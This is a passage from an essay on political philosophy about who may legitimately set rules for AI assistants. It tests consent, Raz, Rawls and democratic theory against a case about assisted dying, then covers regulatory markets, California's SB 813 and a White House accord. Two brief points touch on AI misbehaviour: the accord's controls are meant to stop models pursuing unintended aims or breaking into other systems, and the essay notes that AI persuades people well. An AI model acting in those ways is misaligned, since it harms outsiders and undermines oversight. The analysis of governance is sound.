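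A model supplier can control what a service offers more directly. In 2021 the game designer Jason Rohrer was running Project December, a site that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to let people create their own chatbots. One man had used it to build a simulation of his dead fiancée. OpenAI told Rohrer to restrict what users could create and to install software that monitored their conversations. He refused, partly because he thought the conversations were private, and OpenAI ended his access.

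People with different values disagree about whether a grieving man should be able to talk to an imitation of his fiancée, and about who may read the conversation. OpenAI decided both questions for Rohrer's users, who had never chosen OpenAI, but it could not decide them for everyone. Project December continued with other models, and today Rohrer could start from an open-weight model that no supplier can withdraw. A supplier's rule binds the whole market only if its rivals impose the same rule or have nothing comparable to sell.

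Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, try to define when a supplier has become that powerful. They look for three conditions together: services that rely on the supplier's model cannot easily switch, the supplier sells products that compete with those services, and it can put the services at a disadvantage without raising its price, for example by answering their requests more slowly or keeping new features for itself. Their essay is theoretical and documents no case of a supplier doing this, but the conditions are specific enough to check.

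They propose that such a supplier should give outside services the same quality as its own products. An auditor would compare response times and refused requests for similar customers in the same region, and flag a gap of, say, more than 15% that lasted seven days. The supplier could justify the gap with objective reasons, such as servers that are closer to its own products. It would also have to keep records of which tools and services its models choose, and offer similar customers similar terms.

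A duty of neutrality would help a small provider whose supplier wanted to squeeze it out of business. It would help Rohrer only if somebody ruled that a site for unrestricted chatbots is similar to the supplier's other customers, and that OpenAI's demand for monitoring was not a legitimate safety measure. Besanson and Celani recognise that suppliers can plausibly justify unequal treatment by citing safety or abuse. The duty would therefore move some decisions from the gatekeeper to whoever judged its justifications.

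## Judging whether the makers of common rules have the right to make them

Alder would obey a law forbidding AI systems to discuss assisted dying, because the state could fine it. It would probably also end those conversations if Visa and Mastercard threatened to stop processing its subscription payments over them. The legislature and the card networks both have power over Alder, but that does not show that either has the right to make such a rule.

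Philosophers disagree about what gives anyone the right to make common rules. Some say it comes from the consent of the people subject to the rules, and others say it depends on how well the rules serve those people. Others say it depends on whether opponents of the rules could accept the reasons for them, or on whether everybody had an equal say in making them.

### Consent

A. John Simmons sets the strictest test. Fives, in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, calls him perhaps the most important voice of the last four decades among philosophers who doubt that people have a duty to obey the law. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), Simmons separates two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a kind of state is justified, meaning morally acceptable and better than having no state. The second is whether a state has a right over a particular person. He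 defines legitimacy as an exclusive right to impose binding duties on subjects, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they do not.

Simmons compares states with businesses. A firm can be useful, generous and admirable towards its customers without gaining any right to have you as a customer. He thinks that a good state likewise has no right to rule an unwilling subject, and that only a past interaction between the two can create one. Simmons follows Locke in requiring the subject's free and informed consent, so a state can be legitimate for one resident but not for her neighbour.

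Simmons finds the same distinction in Nozick. If Nozick's argument that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights works, it shows that such a state is justified. But a particular state is legitimate only if enough residents have consented to its operations to give it the greatest entitlement to punish wrongdoing in its territory. A minimal state imposed by a foreign army would not be legitimate. So defending an AI regulator on the grounds that it does only what Nozick's central authority would do shows, at most, that the regulator is a good idea.

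The obvious objection to this test is that hardly any government passes it. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, points out that few people do anything one could reasonably interpret as consent to the near-limitless authority governments claim. Kant offers a deeper objection. He thought nobody's rights are secure without a common law, so a person who refuses to live under one wrongs her neighbours by leaving them insecure, and her consent is not needed. Simmons answers that a peaceful refuser is only a minor threat to a society whose other members are secure.

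That answer is less reassuring if the refuser develops powerful AI systems. But Simmons still gives the neighbours some protection, because he allows a state to demand of unwilling people whatever one person could demand of another if there were no state. Everybody already has a duty not to help a murderer make nerve gas, so a ban on such help gives Alder no new duty, whereas a ban on discussing assisted dying with a willing adult does. Common rules with a lot of value content are therefore the hardest to justify under the consent test.

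### Whether choosing a provider counts as consent

Defenders of the dissolution claim can argue that markets supply the consent that politics lacks, since millions of people have signed up for an assistant and hardly anyone has signed a constitution. The argument is fair when applied to a provider's own rules. If an adult knows that Birch's assistant declines to discuss assisted dying and chooses it when she could easily use Alder's, she has agreed to Birch's policy about as clearly as people agree to anything.

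Now suppose the legislature bans these conversations. Ben, who has a terminal illness and wanted to have one, keeps his subscription to Alder because it is good at explaining his medication. His choice shows he prefers Alder to Birch when both must refuse. He would have made the same choice if he had been delighted with the ban, so nobody can infer from his subscription what he thinks of it. He could not have avoided the ban by choosing another provider, and giving up AI altogether would not get him the conversation either.

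A choice counts as consent to a rule only if refusing would avoid the rule. Ben's choice of provider therefore isn't consent to a rule that binds every provider, since switching wouldn't free him from it. Nagel, in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, describes politics as a competition to put the state's coercive power behind institutions "under which all of us will have to live". Shopping differs because Ben's purchase leaves his neighbour free to buy something else.

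The case that Alder consented is stronger than the case that Ben did, at least if Alder knew about the ban when it entered the country. But Alder cannot consent for its customers by accepting the law in return for access to them.

A more serious reply is that Ben can escape the ban without help from any provider in the country, for example by emigrating. In 1748 David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Simmons adds that states claim virtually all habitable land, so Ben could leave one only by entering another. He also asks what entitles a state to tell people to accept its laws or get off its land. In his view, a state could have a right to the land only through prior authority over the people who live on it or use it, so the demand assumes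 the authority it is supposed to prove.

Running an open-weight model at home is a much better exit. Many AI rules, such as China's registration scheme, apply only to companies that serve the public, so they don't cover a model on Ben's own computer. If the ban works this way, Ben no longer needs to consent to it, because it doesn't stop him from doing anything he wants to do.

But his escape does not make the ban legitimate for those still under it. Suppose that 5 in every 100 patients who want the conversation have a suitable computer and know how to set up a model. The other 95 have not agreed to the ban by failing to get round it, and some will never have heard that they could. The legislature could also forbid developers to publish their models' weights, which would stop patients from running future models themselves. Nor does running a model at home help outsiders. An employer's software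 will still rank a job applicant's CV, whatever model she uses herself.

### Service to the people under the rule

Joseph Raz's best-known test of legitimacy, the *normal justification thesis*, is that an authority is normally legitimate for someone if she is likely to act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by trying to work out what to do herself. He thought consent was mostly irrelevant to legitimacy.

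Hershovitz illustrates the thesis with illness. Andy knows nothing about medicine, so he will probably choose the right drug more often if he follows his doctor's orders. That gives the doctor authority over him in medicine. Dave is a doctor and his mother relies on folk remedies, so she has no medical authority over him. Raz adds that a legitimate order should replace some of the reasons a person would otherwise act on. If Andy followed the doctor only when he already agreed with her, he would lose the benefit of her knowledge.

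An authority can also be useful without knowing more than anybody else. Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, though it hardly matters which, and someone with the power to choose the side helps them all do what they already have reason to do. A standard form for reporting AI incidents would be legitimate on this ground.

On technical questions, Raz's test gives regulators a strong claim to authority over some people and none over others. Suppose an ordinary user can tell whether an assistant's advice about drugs is safe 60% of the time, a regulator 90% and an experienced pharmacist 95%. The regulator's rule then has authority over the user but not the pharmacist, unless there is some other reason for everyone to follow the same rule. On assisted dying, nobody can measure accuracy without first deciding the question that divides Alder from Cedar. Raz also exempts choices that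 people should make for themselves, such as careers and friends, even if a government would choose better. How to talk about one's own death seems a good candidate for this exemption.

Hershovitz mainly objects that Raz's test ignores how an authority makes its decisions. Patients don't much mind how their doctor became an expert as long as she is one, but citizens do mind if a government decides everything behind closed doors, even when it decides well. *The Limits of Razian Authority* treats this as a more potent criticism than the complaint that Raz's theory puts no limits on what an authority may order, and describes the worry as being that the test could not deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. By the same reasoning, an AI company could become a legitimate ruler just because its assistant gave better advice than anybody else.

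Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz offers the wrong kind of reason for authority. For instance, an investor might grow richer by obeying a brilliant financial adviser, but it would be odd for the adviser to feel wronged if the investor ignored her.

Raz could answer by counting fair procedures among the reasons people already have. Hershovitz thinks this would leave Raz's test without content, because it would then agree with whichever rival theory turned out to be true. Raz did accept that taking part in politics has value in itself and can make up for some bad decisions. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he returned to critics who thought he had overlooked a special bond between rulers and ruled, and considered whether consent or membership of a community could create that bond.

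### Reasons that opponents could accept

John Rawls started from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and the good life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he held that political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. He considered citizens reasonable if they are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them when others do, and if they accept that honest people can think carefully about such matters and still disagree.

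The reasons given for a rule matter a great deal under this test. If Cedar asks for its ban on the grounds that God forbids assisted dying, it gives Alder's users no reason they could be expected to accept. Cedar could instead argue that a persuasive machine might push a frightened patient towards death. Alder's users may think the danger small, but they can weigh it without sharing Cedar's religion.

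The test does not settle who is right about assisted dying. In 1997 Rawls, Nozick, Nagel and three other philosophers urged the US Supreme Court to recognise a constitutional right to assistance for some dying patients, and the Court unanimously declined. Under Rawls's theory, someone who lost that case can think the ruling was mistaken and still regard the Court's authority to make it as legitimate.

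The test's weak point is the word "reasonable", because a legislature that classifies Cedar as unreasonable no longer has to justify itself to Cedar, though Cedar must still obey. Reasonable people also disagree about more than religion. Langvatn (2016), in *Legitimate, but unjust; just, but illegitimate*, stresses that citizens disagree about justice too. On this reading of Rawls, a rule may be unjust yet legitimate, and one that seems more just to us may be illegitimate. That is a sensible way to live with disagreement, but it makes the test easier to use for approving a constitution than for deciding what its legislature should tell AI providers.

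### An equal say

Thomas Christiano's *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) defends democracy from the premise that everyone's interests matter equally. People understand their own lives better than other people's, and they tend to mistake what suits them for what is fair. So if one person decides for the rest, even with good intentions, the others cannot see that he is treating them as equals, as they could if everyone had an equal vote. Christiano thinks people owe obedience to the result of a vote because anyone who defies it puts her own judgement above everyone else's. A majority loses this authority if it takes away other people's votes or basic liberties.

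Hershovitz agrees with much of this and adds that moral experts are harder to identify than medical ones. He argues that deciding together can matter more than deciding correctly, though he grants that fair procedures could lose their authority if they kept producing disasters.

Real legislatures give people very unequal say. California has more than sixty times as many people as Wyoming, but each state elects two US senators. In the European Parliament, Germany has 96 seats and Malta has 6, and a Maltese member represents roughly a ninth as many people as a German one.

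Even an equal say is a very small one. Hershovitz quotes Leslie Green's remark that citizens are "law-takers just as individual consumers in a competitive market are price-takers", meaning that each has to accept the law as a shopper accepts the going price. Hershovitz replies that people can also protest, petition and lobby. But a libertarian can fairly point out that the market does more for an individual. Ben can switch to a different assistant tomorrow without persuading anybody, but he would need millions of allies to get a different law. Still, a law can help the job applicant, who gains nothing when Ben switches.

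The harder problem is who gets a vote. The EU's AI Act applies to American companies, and if one of them sells the same product everywhere, a teacher in Brazil will be affected by rules that neither she nor her government helped make. American laws also affect ChatGPT users all over the world. Even within a country, children and most foreign residents can't vote in national elections.

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that a rule giving a vote to everyone a decision affects would, if applied consistently, let almost everyone vote on almost everything. Giving a vote only to people the state can coerce would leave out the Brazilian teacher, even though the decision changes what her AI assistant will say.

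### Six rule-makers under the four tests

The judgements in this table concern each body's usual position, and a particular rule could do better or worse.

| Rule-maker | Consent | Service | Reasons opponents could accept | Equal say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National legislature | Few subjects have given it | Good at setting common standards, doubtful on moral questions | Yes, under a fair constitution and with public reasons | The best of the six, but unequal, and none for foreigners |
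| European Commission | Few people have given it, though companies choose to sell in the EU | Strong on technical enforcement | Usually, since it must give reasons that courts can review | Indirect, through national governments and the European Parliament |
| Court | Defendants seldom agree to be there | Good with the evidence in one dispute, less so with effects on a whole market | Strong, since both sides argue and judges usually explain themselves | Weak, though legislatures can change much of the law that judges apply |
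| Insurer | Yes from policyholders with alternatives, none from their users | Knows what claims cost, but protects its own money | Owes the public no reasons | None |
| Dominant gatekeeper | Weak, since its customers can't refuse | May stop fraud, but may also favour its own products | Owes the public no reasons | None |
| Provider | Yes from willing adult users, none from outsiders | Often knows its system best, but profits from use | Some publish reasons, by choice | None, even if it consults the public |

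People's equal say over those who make common rules can be very indirect, as it is with the European Commission, which proposes most EU laws and can fine the developers of general-purpose AI models. National governments nominate its members and the Parliament votes on them as a group, so a voter in Lyon who dislikes how the Commission treats a chatbot cannot vote any commissioner out.

A libertarian will object that insurers and card networks do not belong in the table, because they don't claim a right to rule anybody. Simmons argues in *Political Obligation and Authority* that a legitimate state has a claim to its subjects' obedience and support. An insurer that refuses to cover frank medical advice makes no such claim. It only declines to do business, which anyone is permitted to do, so it doesn't need a right to rule.

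This reply works well for an insurer with competitors. It is less convincing for Visa and Mastercard, whose joint refusal could close a lawful website almost as surely as a law could. Consent makes a company's choice of customers harmless only if someone else is willing to serve the people it refuses. Visa and Mastercard may have every right to choose their customers one at a time and still lack the right to decide, for a whole society, which legal conversations people can pay for.

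### Private constitutions and the missing public

Providers could try to improve their position in the table by publishing their principles, consulting the public and letting people appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their principles. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that such measures can improve procedure but cannot credibly link a provider to an identifiable political community.

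Abiri relies on a comparison with Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of the company's decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. He thinks the board can make Meta's use of power less arbitrary, but its work doesn't establish why Meta, or the board, should have that much power over public debate. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's public consultations may have produced better rules without entitling OpenAI to make them.

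Abiri distinguishes *thin* legality from *thick*. Thin legality consists of law's outward forms, such as public, stable rules that officials apply consistently. Thick legality also requires that a political community write the rules, hear the reasons for them and be able to challenge them. He proposes three principles for AI:

- **Integration.** Institutions that a community already accepts as rule-makers should adopt the important rules. These could be legislatures, agencies, or industry codes under a regulator's supervision.
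- **Familiarity.** Rules and reasons should appear in plain language and in forms that people already know, with a record of every change.
- **Contestation.** People should be able to get a prompt and impartial second look at a decision, with a remedy if it was wrong.

Abiri's main example of thick legality is a constitution for AI models that the public writes. It would use the method Anthropic developed for training a model to follow a written set of principles. Representative groups of citizens might deliberate on a draft, and a legislature or agency would then have to adopt it or explain its changes. Engineers would turn the text into instructions for the model, and auditors could compare the model's behaviour with the public version. He first set out the idea at length in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), where he argued that such a constitution could express the commitments of a particular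 society, whereas companies often design their systems for a global market.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" differently from Simmons, to mean the widespread belief among people subject to power that its exercise is rightful, and this affects how much he has shown. He cites research in which legal form alone made respondents in China regard controversial policies, including online censorship, as more legitimate, although signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. This finding is useful to a regulator who wants cooperation, but it is also a warning to anyone asking whether the censors have any right to censor, because approval rose without any guarantee of people's rights.

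Simmons objects to belief-based accounts because, if believing in a ruler's right were enough to create it, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination. An AI provider might manage this by subtler means, since AI systems already persuade people well in experiments. So Abiri's proposals are better supported as a way to win acceptance than as proof of a right to rule, though the public authorship he recommends would also do well on Christiano's test.

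A public constitution could also leave Ben worse off. If most of his fellow citizens agree with Cedar, they could write its ban into the constitution, and the ban would then cover every assistant. It would also have much stronger democratic support than Birch's policy had. Abiri wants the public to write the rules for systems that meaningfully affect speech or opportunity, which would surely include the large assistants. He proposes local additions to any rules for models used worldwide. These would help a country that disagrees with the others, but not a minority within it.

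### If every authority needs a higher one

Suppose the FTC orders Alder to change its assistant. The FTC has its powers from Congress, and Congress has its own from the Constitution, which special conventions in the states ratified from 1787 onwards. The existing law, the Articles of Confederation, required every state legislature to agree to amendments. The new Constitution declared that conventions in nine of the thirteen states would be enough to bring it into force among them, so at the top of the chain is a document that helped to authorise itself. The *regress objection* generalises from cases like this:

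1. An authority is legitimate only if a legitimate higher authority has authorised it.
2. The chain of authorisation must go on for ever, run in a circle or stop.
3. No real chain goes on for ever, and an authority in a circle would be authorising itself.
4. If the chain stops, nobody authorised the authority at the top, so neither it nor anything below it is legitimate.

This argument would deny every rule-maker in the table the right to make rules, but it would not rescue the dissolution claim. Alder's ownership of its models and its contracts with its users also depend on courts and legislatures, so a provider would have no more right to its position than the FTC has to its own. Locke and Simmons would reject the argument's first step, because they think authority comes from people who had the right to run their own lives and gave up some of that right. Their view ends the regress for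 anyone who has consented, but authority over everyone else needs another justification.

Hershovitz describes a democratic source of the right to make common rules. A couple can decide together where to live, and a football team can decide which tournament to enter, without a higher body's permission. In an ideal democracy, the people likewise bind themselves, so there is no separate ruler to authorise. Hershovitz admits that this leaves hard questions about who belongs to the group and how much those who lose a vote owe it. A couple knows who its members are, but a people cannot vote on who may vote without first knowing who can take part in that vote.

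Choosing a procedure raises a similar difficulty. Suppose nine people vote on the assisted-dying ban, with five for it and four against. The ban passes by simple majority but fails if it needs two-thirds, which is six votes. So they vote on which rule to use, and the same five prefer a simple majority while the same four prefer two-thirds. If a majority can choose the rule, the five win. If the choice needs two-thirds, neither side wins. According to Hershovitz, Raz used an argument of this kind against theorists who base legitimacy on the fact that people disagree, because people will also disagree about what their disagreement implies. Self-authorisation therefore works reasonably well for an established group that accepts its membership and its voting rule, but it can't explain how the group acquired them, and it gives the Brazilian teacher no reason to accept the group's rules.

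Raz's own theory stops the regress more neatly. A regulator is legitimate for Ben if he really will do better by following it, even if nobody has authorised it. But the theory provides no judge of whether a regulator passes this test. The regulator will say that it does and Alder will say that it doesn't, and if they take the dispute to a third party, they will need some reason to accept its answer. Raz can reply that their disagreement doesn't change the fact of the matter. That reply works for the safety of a drug, where evidence will eventually show that one side is wrong. It helps much less with a value question, because each side has its own account of what doing better would mean.

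Kukathas's answer is to have no highest authority. In his archipelago, communities tolerate one another, and none needs a higher authority's approval to govern its own members. Alder and Birch could live like this indefinitely, each thinking the other mistaken. The regress doesn't arise between them because neither claims authority over the other. But toleration explains only why outsiders should leave Birch alone. It doesn't show that Birch is entitled to govern a member who wants to leave and cannot, and Birch has no claim to govern a job applicant who never joined.

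Mutual toleration requires everyone to practise it, and Cedar will not. Once Cedar has a majority in the legislature, Alder can argue for toleration but cannot enforce it. Alder will then need a court willing to overrule the legislature to protect it, and Cedar will question that court's right to do so.

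## Choosing an authority that settles as few values as possible

None of the rule-makers considered so far has a clear right to settle contested moral questions for everybody, yet outsiders need protection that competition does not give them. One response is an authority that protects people while deciding as little as possible about how they should live. Five arrangements attempt this, each dividing the work differently.

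| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who writes the detail | What providers may still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor against serious harm to outsiders | The legislature | Courts or a regulator | Everything that does no serious harm to outsiders |
| Regulatory market | The government | Private regulators with a licence | Which regulator to hire, and everything outside the government's goals |
| Voluntary agreement | The companies that sign | The same companies | Everything, including whether to keep their promises |
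| Public deliberation | Citizens | Whoever turns their views into rules | Whatever the citizens leave open |
| International prohibitions | The governments that sign | Each government's officials | Everything else that national law allows |

One question can test all five. Ben, who is terminally ill, asks Alder's assistant what the law says about assisted dying and what his options are. He wants an explanation, not encouragement or help with the act. Either of those can be a crime, punishable in England and Wales by up to 14 years in prison. Oregon, Canada and the Netherlands allow some forms of assisted dying, so a correct answer depends on where Ben lives. Alder would like to answer him, Birch would suggest a chaplain, and Cedar thinks no assistant should answer.

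### A floor against serious harm to outsiders

A legislature could forbid only conduct that seriously harms people who never chose the provider. The law would bar Alder's agents from breaking into a hospital's computers, but it would not affect how Birch talks to its own customers. It would protect people who can't protect themselves by switching providers, and leave users to settle their other disagreements by choosing different assistants.

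Whether a legislature can do this without taking sides depends on what it means by "harm". There are at least three candidates:

- **Injury.** Someone causes death, bodily injury or damage to property without the victim's consent.
- **Setback.** Someone leaves another person worse off in any way.
- **Wrongful setback.** Someone leaves another person worse off and violates that person's rights in doing so. The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended roughly this definition in *Harm to Others* (1984).

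| Case | Injury | Setback | Wrongful setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant helps a murderer make nerve gas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A new assistant takes all of a rival's customers | No | Yes | No |
| Hiring software rejects the best applicant because she is a woman | No | Yes | Yes, if she has a right to equal treatment |
| Ben's brother grieves after Ben dies lawfully | No | Yes | Only if Ben had a duty to him to stay alive |

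The setback definition would classify every successful business as harmful, so no legislature could use it. The injury definition is the easiest for a court to apply, and Rothbard would have favored it, but it would not protect the rejected applicant. Feinberg's definition sorts the cases best, but only for people who already agree about which rights everyone has.

I doubt that anyone can define harm neutrally. But a legislature can take fewer sides by listing harms such as deaths, serious injuries and break-ins, instead of banning "harm" in general. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this with its numerical threshold for catastrophic risk. Somebody had to choose the numbers, but hardly anyone thinks companies should be free to exceed them. With a list, the legislature takes sides mainly by leaving harms out, which doesn't force any provider to change. The rejected applicant would have to rely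 on ordinary discrimination law or persuade the legislature to lengthen the list.

Ben would get his answer under a floor of this kind, because he is a user and his death, if he later chooses to die lawfully, is not an injury to an outsider. Alder may explain his options and Birch may decline to, so Ben and his provider decide. Cedar could object that frank conversations make assisted dying seem normal, and that old or disabled people who never use Alder will feel pressure to die sooner. Some disability campaigners sincerely fear this. Cedar would have to persuade the legislature to add this harm if the statute lists harms and requires a direct cause, but would only have to persuade a court if the statute forbids "serious harm" without defining it.

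The floor can come to settle too many values, because each addition to the list may seem reasonable and an ordinary statute cannot stop the next legislature from adding more. It is also unclear whether a child counts as an outsider when her parents chose the assistant.

### Private regulators with public goals

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would separate the goal of regulation from the method. Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes a scheme with four steps:

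1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field must hire one of them, and may switch to another.
4. The government checks the results, and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they protect the public, because the government has fixed that.

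Governments now tend to leave technical details to industry standards bodies, which Hadfield and Clark think works for some subjects but not others. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed safety standards for the steam boilers that kept exploding on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so engineers could write the standards without consulting voters. A standard for bias in AI is different, because choosing a measure of bias means choosing between ideas of fairness. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a report on such measures. ISO's committees consist mainly of industry experts, most of whom work for companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards ISO had produced by summer 2022, and the licence forbade them to share the texts.

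Their scheme leaves the value choices to governments and the methods to private firms. In Ben's case the two are hard to separate. Suppose a government demands that no more than 1 in 10,000 conversations about dying push a user towards suicide, and Alder's rate is 2 in 10,000. An assistant that refuses all such conversations has a rate of zero, so the easiest way for a private regulator to make Alder comply is to have it refuse them. If the government also requires assistants to answer 95% of adults' lawful questions, Birch has to start answering. Either way the government has decided Ben's question, perhaps without meaning to. It could avoid this by setting a goal only for the answers assistants give, such as requiring 99% of their statements about the law to be correct. Alder could then answer and Birch could decline.

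The scheme handles disagreement between countries better. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators test whether facial-recognition systems work equally well for different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels of people. Country A licenses all seven, Country B rejects the one that uses panels, and Country C rejects the three that audit data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, and each country keeps its own idea of fairness. A country that allows assisted dying and one that forbids it could likewise license different regulators for assistants, but Ben would benefit only if he moved to another country.

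A market of regulators also needs enough companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark accept that such a market would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers. Even five might be too few. If a private regulator needs at least two clients to survive, five developers can support at most two regulators, and the smaller one could lose half its income by annoying one client.

Hadfield and Clark cite as warnings the agencies that rated risky investments without formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. Their scheme still needs public money and expertise, but it reduces the number of firms that officials must watch, perhaps from a thousand AI companies to five or ten regulators.

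How the government pays private regulators matters too. *Both eyes open* (2023) studies this with a game theory model. If the government pays a regulator only when it catches a company behaving dangerously, companies learn to behave well under a diligent regulator, which then earns nothing and has no reason to develop better tests. In the model, paying regulators all the time works better, except when they miss something dangerous that they should have caught.

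Independence is already a practical problem. To investigate the attack on Hugging Face, METR used a model from the same family as the attackers and about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's office website. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a related proposal that would cover Clark's company, warns that private regulators would probably have to recruit from the industry they regulate. It suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies and capping the proportion who come from the industry.

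### What California enacted

California considered something close to a regulatory market but passed something much weaker. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the successive versions of the bill.

| | Early version | Version Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | The Attorney General, for renewable three-year terms | The Government Operations Agency, which must develop its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
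| What the bodies do | Certify AI models and applications, and withdraw certificates | Assess the risks of AI systems, and report each year on their own methods |
| What a developer gains | Courts presume that it took reasonable care if its certified model injures someone, unless the victim proves otherwise | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit |

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, another version of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards. The final law does not include one.

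Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these "independent verification organizations", and the state sets no outcome that AI systems must achieve. So the law has the licensing part of a regulatory market, but not the public goal or the requirement that developers buy the service. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it a voluntary framework and the first of its kind in the nation. But Connecticut's governor had signed a pilot programme for similar bodies in June, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), so California's is the first only if a pilot doesn't count.

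The people who shape such a law may have more influence than its modest duties suggest. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it consults consumer and labour groups "as appropriate".

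A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone selling audits of AI systems' compliance with California law to join a public register from 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened one of the rules on independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them only while the audit is under way. Auditors also may not assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months.

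Neither law tells an assistant what to say to Ben, so Alder decides. The auditors could still gain some influence through the courts. If Ben's brother sued, Alder could cite an audit that had approved how it handled such conversations, so a provider that expected lawsuits might adopt whatever the auditors considered careful. Otherwise, the California laws settle few values because they require so little.

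### A voluntary agreement among providers

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord is one page long and commits each company to four layers of control:

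- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they pursue the intended aims, and that keep them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

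The companies agreed to the accord themselves, so it does better on consent than any statute. It can also change faster than a law, and the promise about break-ins would help outsiders if the companies kept it. But the outsiders never agreed to rely on a promise. Voluntary governance also produces "a floor that binds only the signatories", as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out, and the companies that care least about safety have the least reason to sign.

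Trump has since named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). By mid-October Anthropic was quietly pitching its own safety bill to lawmakers, according to a Politico headline cited in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Neither step is a standard that the signatories have agreed on, and Anthropic's lobbying suggests that at least one signatory wants a law as well.

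The accord doesn't mention assisted dying, so each provider decides whether to answer Ben. The signatories' regular meetings could change that. They make ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Meta's assistant, so if they agreed that good practice was to decline such questions, most American users would face something close to a ban. No legislature would have voted for it, and courts could not strike it down under the First Amendment, which restrains governments, not companies. Competition law might stop them, since it limits agreements between rivals to withhold a service, but the companies would say they were acting for safety.

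### Common rules written by the public

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes that communities write their own "value profiles", which any AI system could read and follow. A user could switch on a scientific community's profile for her news and a family-friendly one for a group chat. A subgroup that disagreed with its community could copy the profile and change it. Ben might choose a profile from a secular hospice association and his neighbour one from her church, while both used the same company's assistant. This would give them more choice than competition between providers does, because they could change the values without changing the product.

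All the profiles would operate within "non-negotiable" meta-rules. Mayer derives these from universal human rights, from laws such as those on data protection and hate speech, and from widely accepted norms such as preventing direct harm, protecting minors and promoting ecological sustainability. This is a long list for a framework meant to leave values to communities. Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the American constitution protects it, so there is no consensus on hate speech to draw on. People also disagree about how much comfort or growth to give up for the environment.

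Mayer wants broad democratic processes to make the meta-rules legitimate. But a public that is free to decide might reject one of the rules. In that case, either the rule is negotiable or the process is not really democratic. He acknowledges that establishing and enforcing the rules is a political challenge, and he has not tested the framework.

His model for the democratic process is an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform for finding where groups agree, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared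 that model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

- The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas.
- The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and race.
- The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.
- On contentious subjects, the public's model tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing.

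The experiment shows that a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it less capable. It was one exercise in one country, though, and the researchers decided which statements to merge and how much agreement was enough.

The choice of how much agreement is enough has large effects. Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions, and it can score a statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so that a statement does well only if every group likes it. Here are two invented statements with invented votes:

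| Statement | Group of 700 | Group of 300 | All 1,000 voters | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be honest | 95% agree | 95% agree | 95% agree | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 |
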